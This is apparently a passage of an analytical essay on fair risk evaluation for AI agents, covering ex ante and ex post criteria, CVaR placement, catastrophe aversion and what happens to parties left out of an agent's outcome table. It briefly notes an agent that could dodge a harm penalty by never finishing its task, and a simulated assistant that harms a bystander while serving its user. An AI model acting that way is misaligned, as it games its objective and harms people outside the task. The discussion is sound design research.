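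Fleurbaey gives up the full Pareto principle because people's agreement can depend on ignorance. Ann and Bob are both indifferent between Coin and a certain 2 each, but if they knew how the coin would land, they would know that one of them does better under Coin and the other does worse. An impartial judge already knows that Coin will give one of them 4 and the other 0, but not who will get which. With Shared, the judge knows no more than Ann and Bob do about whether everyone will get 4 or everyone will get 0, and so has no such reason to overrule them.

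The square-root version still conflicts with people's preferences in some cases where nobody's rank can change. Suppose Bob has 1 for certain, and Ann can choose between a certain 4 and an even chance of 6 or 2. She is indifferent between them and will be ahead of Bob either way, but the certain 4 scores 2.25 and the gamble scores about 2.22. Fleurbaey proves that an impartial, continuous criterion that satisfies dominance can respect expected outcomes in all such cases only if it uses a fixed weight for each rank. This supports Adler and Sanchirico's suggestion. With weights of three quarters and one quarter, Ann's two options tie, and the four prospects in the table get the same scores as in its last column.

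### Coin and Fixed again

The new criterion doesn't satisfy Diamond, since Coin and Fixed both score 1. No impartial criterion that respects dominance can rank one above the other on these outcomes, because both prospects leave one person with 4 and the other with 0 in every state.

Fleurbaey (2006) argued in *Assessing risky social decisions* that the tie is correct. His argument starts with a device that has the winner's name written on it. If the name is Ann's, using the device is the same as choosing Fixed. If it is Bob's, an impartial judge should value the result equally. Since the judge's verdict is the same for either name, covering the name shouldn't change it. A tossed coin is much like the covered device, because the way someone throws it already determines how it lands. Fleurbaey adds that a truly random device would make no practical difference, since it would still be certain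 that one person would win and the other would lose.

The argument works only if having had a chance is worth nothing to the person who loses, and Diamond disputed this. Fleurbaey allows that Fixed may involve favouritism, for example if Ann wins because she is the niece of the king's butler. We could then adjust the outcomes, as Broome suggested. If losing a fair toss leaves Bob with 0.25 instead of 0, Coin scores (½√4 + ½√0.25)², or about 1.56, and beats Fixed without violating dominance. Fleurbaey left a theory of such adjustments to future research.

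### Mixing the two approaches

Many people would rank Shared above Coin and Coin above Fixed. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a way to do so in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (1997). They took a weighted average of an ex ante and an ex post evaluation:

score = α × (welfare of the expected outcomes) + (1 − α) × (expected welfare of the outcomes).

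They measured inequality with the Gini index, which for two people gives the weights of three quarters and one quarter used above. With α = ½, Shared scores 2, Safe 1.8, Coin 1.5 and Fixed 1.

In *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities*, Gajdos and Maurin (2004) argued that any reasonable criterion must fall strictly between the two approaches. Their version of dominance applies to both the rows and the columns of the outcome table. One option is better than another if every person's prospect and the distribution in every state are at least as good, and at least one of these is better.

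Under this axiom, giving each person 2 for certain is better than Coin, because people's expected outcomes are the same but the distribution is better in both states. Coin is better than giving each person 1 for certain, because the distributions are equally good but both people's expected outcomes are higher under Coin. So Coin is worth more than 1 each and less than 2 each, whereas an ex post criterion would value it at exactly 1 each and an ex ante criterion at exactly 2 each. Gajdos and Maurin use some further axioms, including one about scaling all incomes up or down together, to extend the result to every prospect on which the two approaches disagree.

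Fleurbaey objects that a mixture "adds up the drawbacks" of its parts. The ex ante part does add its drawback. Coin scores 1 + α, so if α = ½, the mixture ranks Coin above a certain 1.4 each, although 1.4 each is better on heads and on tails. A similar example exists for any α above zero. When the mixture ranks Safe above Coin, it also goes against Ann's and Bob's preferences. However, it isn't excessively cautious in the way square-root welfare is, because the Gini weights don't cause that problem.

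The dispute is about whether Coin is better than giving each person 1 for certain. Fleurbaey's dominance axiom implies that the two are equally good, while Gajdos and Maurin count people's better prospects under Coin as a reason to choose it.

A more elaborate formula doesn't remove this choice. *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations* (Chew and Sagi, 2012) adds a term for how people's outcomes vary together, so that its measure can favour both shared fates and lotteries between unfair allocations. But any impartial criterion that ranks Coin above Fixed on these outcomes violates Fleurbaey's dominance axiom. Alex Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey later developed a theory that values equality in both outcomes and life chances. *Egalitarianism about expected utility* objects that their measure of life chances conflicts with some of the ideas behind it, and that extending it to populations of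 different sizes brings in the problems of average utilitarianism, which judges a population by its average well-being.

### People who face no risk

A less obvious weakness of the expected equally distributed equivalent is that the outcomes of people whom a choice doesn't affect can change the ranking. Suppose Bob has 2 for certain, and Ann can choose between a certain 2 and an even chance of 4.5 or 0. If we use the minimum as the welfare function, the certain option scores 2 and the gamble scores ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, so Ann shouldn't gamble. If Bob has 5 instead, the certain option still scores 2 but the gamble scores 2.25, so she should. Ann's choice doesn't affect Bob in either case. We could ignore him if we ranked the options by the sum of expected outcomes or by the expected sum of square roots.

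Fleurbaey points out that the only people who face no risk are the dead. His criterion can therefore make the right decision about a future risk depend on how well past generations lived. Leaving those generations out would make the evaluation depend on when we made it. A designer who uses this criterion also can't limit the outcome table to people whose outcomes the agent can change, because everyone else's outcomes may affect the ranking.

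Fleurbaey shows that we would have to give up any aversion to inequality if we added an axiom that lets a group take an equal risk whenever all its members expect to gain and the risk affects nobody else. The following three options for Ann and Bob illustrate this.

| Option | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gambles alone | 4.01, 2 | 0.01, 2 |
| Nobody gambles | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
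| Both gamble together | 2.99, 2.99 | 0.99, 0.99 |

Ann expects 2.01 if she gambles alone, so by the new axiom gambling alone is better than not gambling. If they gamble together, each expects only 1.99, so not gambling is better than gambling together. Gambling alone must therefore be better than gambling together. But gambling together gives almost the same total in each state and divides it equally. A judge who dislikes inequality would prefer its result on both heads and tails, so by dominance it can't be worse. If the judge's dislike of inequality is very weak, a margin smaller than 0.01 produces the same contradiction. In general, dominance and the new axiom together imply that we must rank options by a weighted sum of expected outcomes. This is Harsanyi's conclusion, reached here from much weaker assumptions.

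Fleurbaey calls this a serious challenge and offers several replies. The most persuasive is that we have reason to care whether future people might end up worse off than their ancestors. With rank weights, the criterion discourages later generations only from risks that might leave them worse off than earlier ones, which resembles familiar ideas about sustainability. He also suggests that leaving out the dead would rarely cause inconsistency in practice, because most decisions affect people who are alive now. Neither reply helps much when Ann's gamble might take her above or below a living neighbour who has no stake in it.

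### When people differ in their attitudes to risk

We have so far used Ann's and Bob's numbers to compare how well off they are, and the averages of those numbers to measure how much each person values a risky prospect. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, found that these two uses can conflict when people have different attitudes to risk.

Suppose two people both want more income, but one is cautious and judges gambles by the average square root of income, while the other judges them by average income. Once the outcome is known, we consider them equally well off if they have the same income. Both are offered the same gamble, an even chance of 10,000 or 40,000. They would be equally well off in either state, so by dominance they are equally well off with the gamble. They are also equally well off with a certain 22,500. The cautious person is indifferent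 between the gamble and the certain amount, because the average of √10,000 and √40,000 is 150, which is the square root of 22,500. So the other person must also be equally well off with both. But that person prefers the gamble, because its average income is 25,000.

We must therefore give up dominance, respect for people's preferences, or the view that attitudes to risk don't matter when there is no risk. In the working paper that preceded the article, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020) show that the contradiction also arises for a whole population of equals, so Pareto for equal risk is enough to produce it. Their earlier solution combined the equally distributed equivalent with people's own attitudes to risk, for a population whose members and preferences don't change. The new result seriously undermines that solution when the members and preferences do change, as they will with future generations.

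If we gave up dominance, we could value each prospect at the certain income its owner would accept instead. The cautious person's gamble would then be worth 22,500. If the other person had an even chance of 9,000 or 37,000, that gamble would be worth 23,000. We would have to call the cautious person worse off even though they will be richer in every state.

Fleurbaey and Zuber prefer the other two solutions. One treats caution as a burden that makes a person worse off even when their income is certain. The other applies the same utility function to everyone who has the same preferences over riskless outcomes, even if the function doesn't match their own attitudes to risk. But Fleurbaey and Zuber know of no theory for choosing a reasonable function.

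## Where to place the risk measure: on each person, on the total or across people

The criteria in the last two sections mostly take a plain average over states. A designer who wants more protection against bad states can replace that average with a risk measure such as CVaR, but must then choose whether to apply it to each person's outcome, the total for everybody, or the spread of outcomes across people. For Ann and Bob, any of the four prospects can come first or joint first depending only on this choice.

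### Five ways to score the same prospects

In the table, CVaR is the average over the worst 50% of cases. Heads and tails are equally likely, so this is the result in the worse of the two states. The last two rows use the plain average over states and apply caution across people instead, by taking the minimum.

| Placement | Formula | Fixed | Coin | Shared | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the total | CVaR(x₁ + … + xₙ) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.6 |
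| Sum of individual CVaRs | CVaR(x₁) + … + CVaR(xₙ) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Lowest individual CVaR | min(CVaR(x₁), …, CVaR(xₙ)) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Expected minimum | E[min(x₁, …, xₙ)] | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Lowest expectation | min(E[x₁], …, E[xₙ]) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |

CVaR of the total is computed on the sum of Ann's and Bob's outcomes. Fixed and Coin both produce a total of 4 in every state, so neither carries any risk by this measure, even though Fixed gives Ann 4 and Bob 0. If the agent faces the same choice every day, it can pick Fixed each time and never give Bob anything.

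The sum of individual CVaRs puts Fixed alone in first place, even though it looks more protective because it considers each person's bad states separately. Moving from Fixed to Coin removes Ann's guarantee, which lowers her CVaR from 4 to 0. It also gives Bob a chance to gain, but his CVaR stays at 0 because his worse state is still 0. Fixed also ranks above Coin under milder caution. With CVaR at 80%, Coin scores 3 and Fixed still scores 4, and the two tie only at 100%. Applying caution to each person separately therefore favours a certain loss for one person over a risk for two.

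The lowest individual CVaR avoids this by counting only the person with the worst prospects. Here it is the lowest number anywhere in a prospect, so Safe ranks first by a wide margin. Safe would still rank first if Shared gave both people 100 on heads.

The expected minimum ranks Shared above Safe because it doesn't penalize risk as long as nobody falls behind. The lowest expectation ranks Coin equal to Shared, as Epstein and Segal's quadratic function did.

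The first two rows differ only for Coin, where the total has a CVaR of 4 and the separate CVaRs add up to 0. The whole gap comes from one person's gain cancelling the other's loss in the total. The two calculations would always agree for plain averages but can differ for CVaR. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) gives this failure to add up as one reason why risks to several parties need their own treatment.

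### The same choice in finance

Financial regulators face this problem when they measure systemic risk, the danger that a whole system of firms will collapse. Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*, describe an economy by an outcome table with a row for each firm and a column for each scenario. They keep monotonicity and other conditions from single-firm risk measures, such as the condition that doubling every loss doubles the risk.

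Chen and colleagues' new condition is preference consistency. If a regulator prefers one economy's pattern of losses in every scenario, that economy can't be the riskier one overall. This is essentially Fleurbaey's dominance axiom. They proved that any risk measure meeting this condition and the others must be calculated in two steps. An aggregation function turns the losses in each scenario into one number, and then an ordinary risk measure is applied to those numbers.

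The argument is like Fleurbaey's, except that the value of a pattern of losses is the risk of an economy with that pattern in every scenario, rather than the equally distributed equivalent. Preference consistency implies that the overall risk depends only on the list of these values.

Two rows of the table above fail this condition because they don't rank Fixed and Coin equally. The sum of individual CVaRs puts Fixed ahead by 4, and the lowest expectation puts Coin ahead by 2.

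The lowest individual CVaR also fails, though showing this takes four equally likely states. Suppose Ann gets 0 in the first state and 4 in the others, while Bob gets 0 in the second and 4 in the others. The worst half of each person's states averages 2, so the score is 2. If both people instead got 0 in the first two states and 4 in the last two, the score would be 0, even though the lowest outcome in each state would be the same. Only CVaR of the total and the expected minimum pass, and both combine people's outcomes before accounting for chance.

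Passing doesn't make CVaR of the total a good measure. Chen and colleagues object that it nets one firm's profits against another's losses, which suits an investor who owns all the firms but may not suit a regulator. As Moallemi explains in Columbia Business School's *Unraveling Systemic Risk*, a regulator can't take money from profitable firms to subsidize those going bankrupt. The designer of a delivery car is usually in the same position, since an injured bystander won't receive any of the operator's gains unless there is a compensation arrangement.

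One of their alternatives, based on the price of insuring bank deposits, adds up losses and ignores gains. We can adapt it to Ann and Bob by counting only how far each person falls below 2. The combined shortfall is 2 in every state under Fixed and Coin, 0 or 4 under Shared, and 0.4 under Safe. If we judge each option by its worse state, Safe is now clearly best. But this measure is still the same whether Bob bears a shortfall of 2 alone or each person bears 1. A regulator who cares about that difference has to choose an aggregation function that penalizes concentrated losses.

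Chen and colleagues also use the framework to divide the system's risk among the firms, so that no group of firms is assigned more risk than it would face on its own. A tax based on this division can make each firm take account of the losses its decisions impose on others.

### Is it worse if everyone loses together?

CVaR of the total ranks Coin well above Shared, while the expected minimum does the opposite. Both prospects give each person an even chance of 4, so the measures differ on whether it is better for everyone to get the same outcome.

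*Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) presents the same choice with lives at stake. Four passengers are on a sinking boat, and the lifeboat holds two. The skipper can draw lots, so that exactly two people die, or let all four board, with an even chance that the lifeboat sinks and everyone dies. Each passenger has a 50% chance of survival either way.

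Economists call a preference for the first option catastrophe aversion. In general, it means preferring the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same expected number. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, point out that ex ante criteria are neutral on this question because they depend only on each person's prospects. An inequality-averse expected equally distributed equivalent ranks the shared fate higher.

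Applying CVaR to the number of deaths makes catastrophe aversion easy to express. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, compares three risks to 1,000 people, each with one expected death:

| Risk | Each person's chance of death | Average deaths in the worst 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone independently faces a 1 in 1,000 chance | 1 in 1,000 | about 6 |
| A 1 in 10 chance that everyone faces an independent 1 in 100 chance | 1 in 1,000 | about 19 |
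| A 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

A measure applied to each person separately gives these risks the same value, but CVaR of the total gives them very different values. Linnerooth-Buyer adds that people may dislike the last risk both for the number of deaths and because a single draw decides everyone's fate. CVaR of the total accounts only for the number of deaths.

### Keeney's conflict between equal risks and fewer catastrophes

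We might want an agent both to spread risks evenly and to avoid catastrophes. Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that these aims conflict. Suppose Ann has a 0.2 chance of dying and Bob has none, and a new policy would give each of them an independent 0.1 chance. The policy would spread the risk evenly without changing the expected number of deaths, but it would raise the chance that both die from 0 to 0.01.

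| Chances of death (Ann, Bob) | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Equalizing the risks makes both extremes more likely. Let u(k) be society's utility when k people die, and suppose that society follows expected utility theory. It prefers the equal risks if

0.81u(0) + 0.18u(1) + 0.01u(2) > 0.80u(0) + 0.20u(1).

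Subtracting the common terms and multiplying by 50 leaves

½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1).

So society would rather have an even chance of no deaths or two deaths than one death for certain. This is risk-seeking over the number of deaths, and catastrophe aversion requires the opposite inequality. The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If we move a risk of δ from a person with chance p₁ to one with a smaller chance p₂, the probability that both die rises by δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ), which is positive for any transfer that narrows the gap without reversing it.

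The derivation assumes that society's utility depends only on how many people die. Gajdos and colleagues describe later proposals that score the equality of individual risks and the number of deaths separately, then combine the scores. Society can then dislike both unequal risks and catastrophes, but it still has to trade equality against avoiding catastrophes whenever equalizing the risks makes the number of deaths more variable.

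Even two separate scores can leave out who dies with whom. Gajdos and colleagues imagine five factory workers and three possible rotas. Each rota has four shifts, each shift has a 1 in 8 chance of a fatal accident, and at most one accident can happen. Each worker's risk is the same under all three rotas, and so are the chances of no deaths, one death and three deaths. But in one rota the first worker has a 1 in 4 chance of dying alone, and in another that worker can die only alongside two colleagues. This difference matters to someone who thinks it is worse to die alone, and only the full outcome table shows it.

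Keeney also assumed that the risks are independent. If we drew lots to decide who takes the original 0.2 risk, as with Diamond's coin, Ann and Bob would each have a 0.1 chance of dying but would never die together, so the chances of zero, one and two deaths would stay the same.

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) show in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that whether equalizing risks makes a catastrophe more likely depends on how the risks are correlated. Two people with independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4 have a 1/8 chance of both dying. If a policy equalizes their risks at 3/8 each, the chance that both die can be anything from 0 to 3/8. It exceeds the original 1/8 unless the policy also makes the two risks negatively correlated, with a correlation of −1/15 or lower.

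New technology may often make people's outcomes more correlated. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars, which could even out differences between good and bad drivers but crash every car on the same day if the software had a bug. The same is plausibly true of a fleet of vehicles running one policy.

With more than two people, correlations between pairs are not enough to determine the chance that everyone dies, so a designer who estimates only those correlations could miss that risk. Bernard and colleagues construct a case with three people whose risks of death are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2, with zero correlation between any two. Equalizing the risks at 1/2 each, still with no pairwise correlation, raises the variance of the number of deaths from 5/8 to 6/8 but lowers the chance that all three die from 1/8 to zero.

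### What people choose in surveys

In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Hammerton and colleagues presented Keeney's conflict to 118 members of the public. They asked them to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1 in 100 risk of death for each member. The second option has a 26% chance of two or more deaths. One hundred people chose the certain death, which the researchers interpret as catastrophe aversion outweighing a preference for equal risks.

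But the victim was anonymous. If everyone was equally likely to be the victim, each person's risk was 1 in 100 under both options, so avoiding a catastrophe didn't require making the risks unequal. The result also didn't replicate. Rheinberger and Treich report that when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

Later survey results mostly agree with the replication. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results, including the 1982 one. By my count of their classifications, 13 show acceptance of catastrophes, three show aversion and three are mixed. In one survey about the London Underground, 67% of 222 people thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the reverse.

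Some of this apparent preference for catastrophe is probably a preference for fairness. Keller and Sarin also asked how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Giving everyone the same dose left each person with a 10% risk of death. Giving it all to the 50 northerners left them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. All but one of the 53 people asked chose equal doses. That counts as accepting catastrophe because it makes the number of deaths more variable, but the variance is 9 with equal doses and 8.75 otherwise, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. People's choices almost perfectly matched their views about which option was fairer.

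The wording of the question also affects people's choices. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about an epidemic threatening 600 people, 72% chose the certain outcome when the question described the outcomes as lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when it described them as deaths. The type of hazard may matter too, since one of the three studies that found aversion concerned nuclear accidents, while a similar study of road accidents found acceptance.

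All these choices were hypothetical, and Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people may not feel the difference between large numbers of deaths. The surveys therefore give a designer little reason to claim public support for catastrophe aversion, but they are also weak evidence that the public would support a policy that accepts catastrophes.

### Counting the harm that a catastrophe does to others

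Fleurbaey thinks catastrophe aversion, a special aversion to many deaths at once, is attractive only when we worry that a disaster for one generation threatens the existence of the next. In that case, he argues, we should count later generations' outcomes too, and then we don't need catastrophe aversion.

In Keeney's example, count each death as a loss of 1, and suppose that if Ann and Bob both die, later people lose a further L. The expected loss is 0.2 with the unequal risks and 0.2 + 0.01L with the equal ones. If L is 5, equalizing the risks adds 0.05 to the expected loss, all of which falls on later people. Including their loss makes the double death worse than two separate deaths, even in a plain expected total.

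Direct counting can also explain why our intuitions about shared fates vary. Rheinberger and Treich note that the US president and vice president don't travel together, because losing both would leave the country without its leaders, a harm beyond the two deaths. They also quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of them defective, should fly together. Each member's risk of dying is the same however the family divides itself, but flying together nearly eliminates the chance that some of them will survive to grieve for the others.

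Finance has a similar device. One of the aggregation functions in Chen and colleagues' framework includes contagion, in which a firm that can't pay its debts causes losses at other firms. The function adds up the unpaid debts and the weighted cost of rescue money, so a widespread failure can cost more than one would expect from the initial losses.

Fleurbaey's reply is persuasive for disasters that might end or cripple a society. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks that 300 deaths in one crash are worse than 300 separate deaths even after counting every effect on other people. That person still has a reason to apply a risk measure to the total, although the measure may then favour concentrating risk on a few people, which Fleurbaey and Keeney both regard as unfair.

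### Averaging over the worst-off people

We can also apply CVaR across people instead of states. It then averages the outcomes of the worst-off share of the population. With only Ann and Bob, the worst-off half is one person, so CVaR at 50% is the minimum of their two outcomes. The last two rows of the first table therefore use this measure. The expected minimum applies it within each state, and the lowest expectation applies it to each person's average outcome.

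With 100 people and a share of 10%, the measure is the average outcome of the ten worst-off. This is a special case of the rank weights in the previous section, with a weight of one tenth for each of the ten lowest ranks and zero for the rest. The zeros are a weakness because a policy could harm the eleventh-worst-off person without changing the score, as long as that person did not fall into the bottom ten. Giving some weight to the average outcome of all 100 people would fix this.

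Williamson and Menon proposed CVaR as a fairness measure for machine learning in 2019. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) describes their measure as the worst average loss for any subgroup of a given size. If the average loss among the worst-off 10% is 5, then no group that makes up at least 10% of the population can have an average loss above 5, whatever its members have in common. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) notes that the method can even out a model's performance when nobody has recorded people's sex or ethnicity. However, a minority smaller than the chosen share can still have an average loss above the limit.

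If we know the groups, we can apply CVaR to them directly. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) uses CVaR to relax a standard based only on the group with the largest fairness gap. *Quantile Risk Control* instead applies CVaR separately within two groups of nursery-school applicants, divided by their families' finances, so that the worst results in each group count.

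These uses don't settle how to handle chance. If we put everyone's outcomes in every state into one list and take its CVaR, Fixed, Coin and Shared all become the list 0, 0, 4, 4. No measure that depends only on the distribution can then distinguish a burden that always falls on Bob from a fair lottery or an outcome that everyone shares.

Burgh and Melo (2026), in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, apply risk measures across people to decisions such as whom to admit to college. They interpret law invariance as anonymity, because the planner considers only how welfare is distributed, not who gets it. With data on college attendance, their risk-averse planner shifted admissions towards people with lower welfare without giving any group special weight. With data from a job-training programme, risk aversion didn't change the assignment.

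Burgh and Melo first replace each person's outcome with the average for people who have the same observed characteristics, then apply the risk measure to those averages. They use averages because the data never show how the same person would have fared under the other decision. Averaging hides bad luck among people with the same characteristics. If Coin applied to two such people, both would enter the calculation with 2, although one ends up with 0.

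They prove that the best score computed from these averages can't be lower than the best score for actual outcomes. It can be too high by at most K₀, a limit on how far anyone's outcome can fall below the average for similar people. In the Coin example K₀ is 2, so if the score computed from averages is 2, the true score could be 0.

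## What the designer must specify, and what happens to whoever is left out

In Ann and Bob's table, the two people, the common scale and the fair coin were given. For a real agent, a designer has to build the table, and no criterion can correct a bad entry. Leaving a person out is among the hardest mistakes to notice, because the omission doesn't show in the agent's score.

### Filling in the table

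The designer must first list the affected parties, and can easily leave some out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies. An order affects the vendor, a rival's revenue and the manufacturer's cash, and if the product matters for safety, it also changes the risk to workers. None of them took part in the decision to let the agent place orders. If the designer leaves the workers off the list, the mistake can be found only outside the agent, through accident reports, complaints or a deliberate search.

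Each party then needs an outcome scale. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest listing the aims of a task and asking why each one matters until the answers reach something fundamental. For instance, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time". The designer then looks for a way to measure each fundamental aim. If there is none, Shi and Knox advise splitting the aim into more concrete parts. If the agent can game one measure, they advise using several that are hard to game together.

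One proposed measure for collisions is the car's peak acceleration, or how abruptly its acceleration changes. This may work for passengers, but it works badly for pedestrians, because a 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by only a little over 2 km/h in the impact. A sign of a bad measure is that the recorded outcomes look fine while other evidence, such as hospital records, shows more harm.

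Adding outcomes requires comparable units. Suppose one option gives Ann 4 and Bob 1, and another gives them 2 each. The totals are 5 and 4, but if one of Bob's points is worth three of Ann's, they become 7 and 8. The total doesn't need a common zero, because adding 10 to all of Bob's outcomes raises every option's total by the same amount. A criterion based on the worst-off person does need a common zero, because those 10 points could change who is worst off. A designer can look for errors by changing the exchange rate and checking whether the agent's choice changes. If it does, somebody has to justify the rate.

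Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a way to avoid converting between units. The designer sets how much task performance the agent may give up, and the agent reduces its side effects as much as it can within that limit. They warn that this doesn't suit safety-critical harms, because the agent still prioritizes the task.

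The designer must also choose whether to record each person's outcome as a level or as a change from a baseline. If one neighbour has 100 and loses 2, while another has 10 and loses 1, the second is worse off but the first has lost more. A rule that protects the worst-off person would protect the second neighbour if the designer records levels and the first if the designer records changes.

A designer who scores changes in people's outcomes must also choose a baseline. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) compares other agents' prospects at the end of a task with their prospects at the start and ignores improvements, so the agent loses by harming others but gains nothing by helping them. Another option is to compare with what would have happened without the agent. Suppose a patient's condition would fall from 10 to 4 without help, but falls only to 6 with a care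 robot. The patient is 4 points worse off than at the start but 2 points better off than without the robot. The designer can test a baseline by scoring a robot that does nothing. If the score drops as the patient declines, the baseline counts harm that the robot didn't cause.

A time horizon that is too short leaves out late harms, and heavy discounting gives them little weight. With a discount of 1% per step, a loss of 100 that arrives after 500 steps counts for only about 0.66. The end point can also create bad incentives. In one version of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' approach, the agent considers other people's prospects only when it finishes its task, so it might avoid the penalty for harming them by never finishing. They prove that this can't benefit the agent if every step carries a negative reward, there is no discounting and at least one policy is certain to finish. Two signs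 of a badly chosen horizon are an agent that stalls and a ranking of policies that changes when the designer doubles the length of the test.

Weights determine how much each party counts, but their effect depends on the formula. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give each party a "caring coefficient", and in one formula they multiply each party's expected outcome by its coefficient and then take the minimum. Suppose Ann expects 4 and Bob expects 3. Doubling Bob's coefficient turns his 3 into a 6, so Ann now counts as the worst-off and the agent stops protecting Bob. If the outcomes were losses of 4 and 3, doubling his coefficient would protect him more. A designer can catch this error by raising one party's weight and checking that the party does better.

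Shi and Knox set the weights by asking someone to compare pairs of invented runs. If that person would rather have the operator lose 1 than have a bystander lose 0.1, a point of the bystander's outcome must weigh more than ten of the operator's. Each question is meant to halve the range of weights that fit the answers so far. They never ask a question that earlier answers have settled, so the answers never conflict, even when one is careless. Repeating a few questions would be a sensible check. No answer can reveal a missing party, because every question is about outcomes already on the list.

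Finally, the designer needs probabilities. If a bystander steps into the road on 5% of trips, as in the delivery-car example, there is a 36% chance that 20 test trips will include no such event. In that case, a designer who relied on those trips alone would put the risk at zero. Later trips would reveal the error, but for rarer events this could take a very long time.

Keeping outcomes separate makes it easier to tell whether a probability or a weight is wrong. In the earlier example of the vase and the dog, Hayes and colleagues point out that the robot may have overestimated the chance of hitting the dog or given too much weight to a harmless bump.

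### When separate forecasts are enough

The designer needs only each party's own distribution of outcomes to compute the lowest individual CVaR, or any other criterion built from each party's own prospects, and can estimate those distributions separately, even from different data. Computing the CVaR of the total or the expected minimum requires the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of the parties' outcomes.

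Coin and Shared prove the point. Ann's and Bob's separate distributions are the same under both, but CVaR of the total ranks Coin higher and the expected minimum ranks Shared higher. No calculation from the separate distributions could tell the two prospects apart. (The plain expected total is an exception among criteria on totals, because averages add up however the outcomes are correlated.)

Specifying the joint distribution can take far more numbers than specifying each party's distribution separately. With ten parties and five possible outcomes for each, it takes 9,765,624 numbers instead of 40. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) gives a method for learning the joint distribution of returns from several sources of reward, which could in principle be several parties. *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024)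 shows that having more than one source of reward creates new computational and statistical difficulties.

A designer who has already chosen a criterion can often record only the total or the minimum for each simulated run. This saves work unless someone later wants a different criterion and nobody kept the individual outcomes.

A model that wrongly assumes outcomes are independent can still forecast each party's outcomes accurately. The error shows only when someone looks at the parties together and finds that their bad outcomes coincide more often than the model predicted.

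### Why no formula protects an unlisted person

Suppose *n* listed parties have outcomes x₁ to xₙ, and let D(π) be the joint distribution of those outcomes under policy π. Suppose also that the risk measure ρ depends only on the distribution it receives, as the average and CVaR do.

An ex ante criterion computes W(ρ(x₁), …, ρ(xₙ)). D(π) determines each party's own distribution, which determines each ρ(xᵢ) and therefore the score. An ex post criterion computes ρ(W(x₁, …, xₙ)). D(π) determines the distribution of W, and therefore this score too. It follows that

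if D(π) = D(π′), then π and π′ get the same score,

whatever W and ρ are, and whatever happens to anyone who isn't on the list. For ex ante criteria, it is enough that each party's separate distribution is the same. Some risk measures also depend on which states the outcomes occur in, and for those the result holds if the listed parties get the same outcomes in every state.

A tiny gain for the listed parties is enough to break a tie. If π′ ruins a stranger and gives each listed party 0.01 more in every state, any criterion that rises when all listed parties do better will rank π′ higher. In a related result for language models, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) writes the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part, and shows how a policy can be optimal for the training reward but suboptimal for the true one.

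How often leaving someone out hurts them depends on the situation. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid, with boxes that could block people's way and that the assistant could move. They trained the assistant to increase only the user's empowerment, meaning how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Compared with a reference assistant, the trained one reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions.

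These rates are weak evidence about real homes or offices, because boxes in a confined space make conflict likely. But the cramped layout can't fully explain them, because the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm.

### Spread and Dump

Making an agent more cautious can lead to worse outcomes if its list of affected people is incomplete. Suppose an agent must choose between two policies that affect three listed neighbours and one unlisted person. Under Spread, each neighbour has a 10% chance of losing 10, and the unlisted person loses nothing. Under Dump, each neighbour loses 1.5 for certain, and the unlisted person loses 20.

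| Criterion | Spread | Dump, listed parties only | Dump, all four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | −3 | −4.5 | −24.5 |
| Lowest individual CVaR at 10% | −10 | −1.5 | −20 |
| CVaR of the total at 10%, if the neighbours' losses are independent | −12.9 | −4.5 | −24.5 |

Including the fourth person doesn't change Spread's scores. When the list omits that person, Spread ranks higher on expected total, but Dump ranks higher on both cautious criteria. When the list includes everyone, Spread ranks higher on all three.

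The result holds without extreme caution, since Dump overtakes Spread on the lowest individual CVaR as soon as the share of worst cases falls below two thirds. It also holds however the neighbours' losses are correlated, because Spread's CVaR of the total at 10% ranges from −30 to −10 depending on the correlation, which is always worse than −4.5.

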